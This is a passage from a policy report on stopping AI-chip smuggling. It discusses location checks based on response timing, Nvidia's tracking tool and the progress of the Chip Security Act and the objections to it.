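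Participants would still disagree about particular cases. In the draft agreement, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block a finding against itself. A national customs service could hold cargo on its own territory without the body's permission, which is a good reason to leave that power with the states. If a major power shipped chips under its own protection, for example in military aircraft, other states could not seize them without risking conflict.

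### Chips that report their location

Officers would get better tips if missing chips could be detected remotely, and one way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the same kind of challenge that an inspector could use to expose a replica, which the chip signs and returns. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within five milliseconds can be no more than about 500 km away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, cannot reply to a Singapore server fast enough to seem local.

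Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), an article for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Nvidia already sells Fleet Intelligence, a tool that combines response times with operating data from the servers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States. BIS uses the tool's records in its audits, and the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

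That is a very small share of the world's stock. The requirement would also not cover several kinds of buyers in the smuggling cases: Janford Realtor and EarthMade were American companies, and Flying Tiger traded servers. Nvidia has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

The same article cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is accurate enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is in China, but it may not be enough for a cap. A country could move chips from a declared data centre to a secret one across the same city, and the response times would hardly change.

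A more basic limit is that a chip in a crate has no power and cannot respond, so the method would not let officers follow a server from Taipei to Hong Kong. They would know only that it had stopped responding or had never started, and the reason may be that it is under repair or that its new building has no electricity yet. Still, if hundreds of new servers failed to respond, that would be a strong reason to visit the buyer and hold its next order. In the Manhattan case, a check of this kind could have given a warning within weeks of the shipments in April and May 2025, whereas Supermicro's audit did not take place until August.

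Smugglers could also take chips offline permanently or try to extract their secret keys. Owners of existing chips might refuse to install the necessary software. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have physical access to the chips until better protections exist. They cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and they think older chips could be adapted in one or two years if governments already knew where those chips were.

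### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act could require some form of tracking for American AI chips sent abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and by July senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill along with the AI Overwatch and MATCH acts, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

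Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. As of 4 December, the act was not yet law, and the text of the defence bill was expected within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good.

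The industry's position has also shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. At a Senate hearing on the day of Scott's endorsement, Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier dismissals.

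The act may not lead to location checks at all. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March version would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that periodic visits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. The replicas in the Manhattan case show that this worry is realistic. The department could solve the problem by requiring surprise visits in its regulations, although inspectors abroad would still need the host country's consent.

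Others object to location checks because, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues, they could make chips and the systems that depend on them less secure. Supporters reply that, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains, the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. This answers the fear that Washington could turn off a customer's chips, but it does not entirely answer the security objection, because any software that replies to outside messages gives hackers something to attack. Scher and colleagues go further than the bill by listing remote deactivation among the methods that a coalition could use.

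The Chip Security Act's reporting requirement may be its most useful part for officers trying to stop shipments. Chipmakers would have to tell the government when their products may have been diverted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. If they reported promptly, BIS could pass the information to customs officers in a transit country while the buyer's next shipment was still on its way. The tracking requirement would take longer, since the March version of the act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose it.
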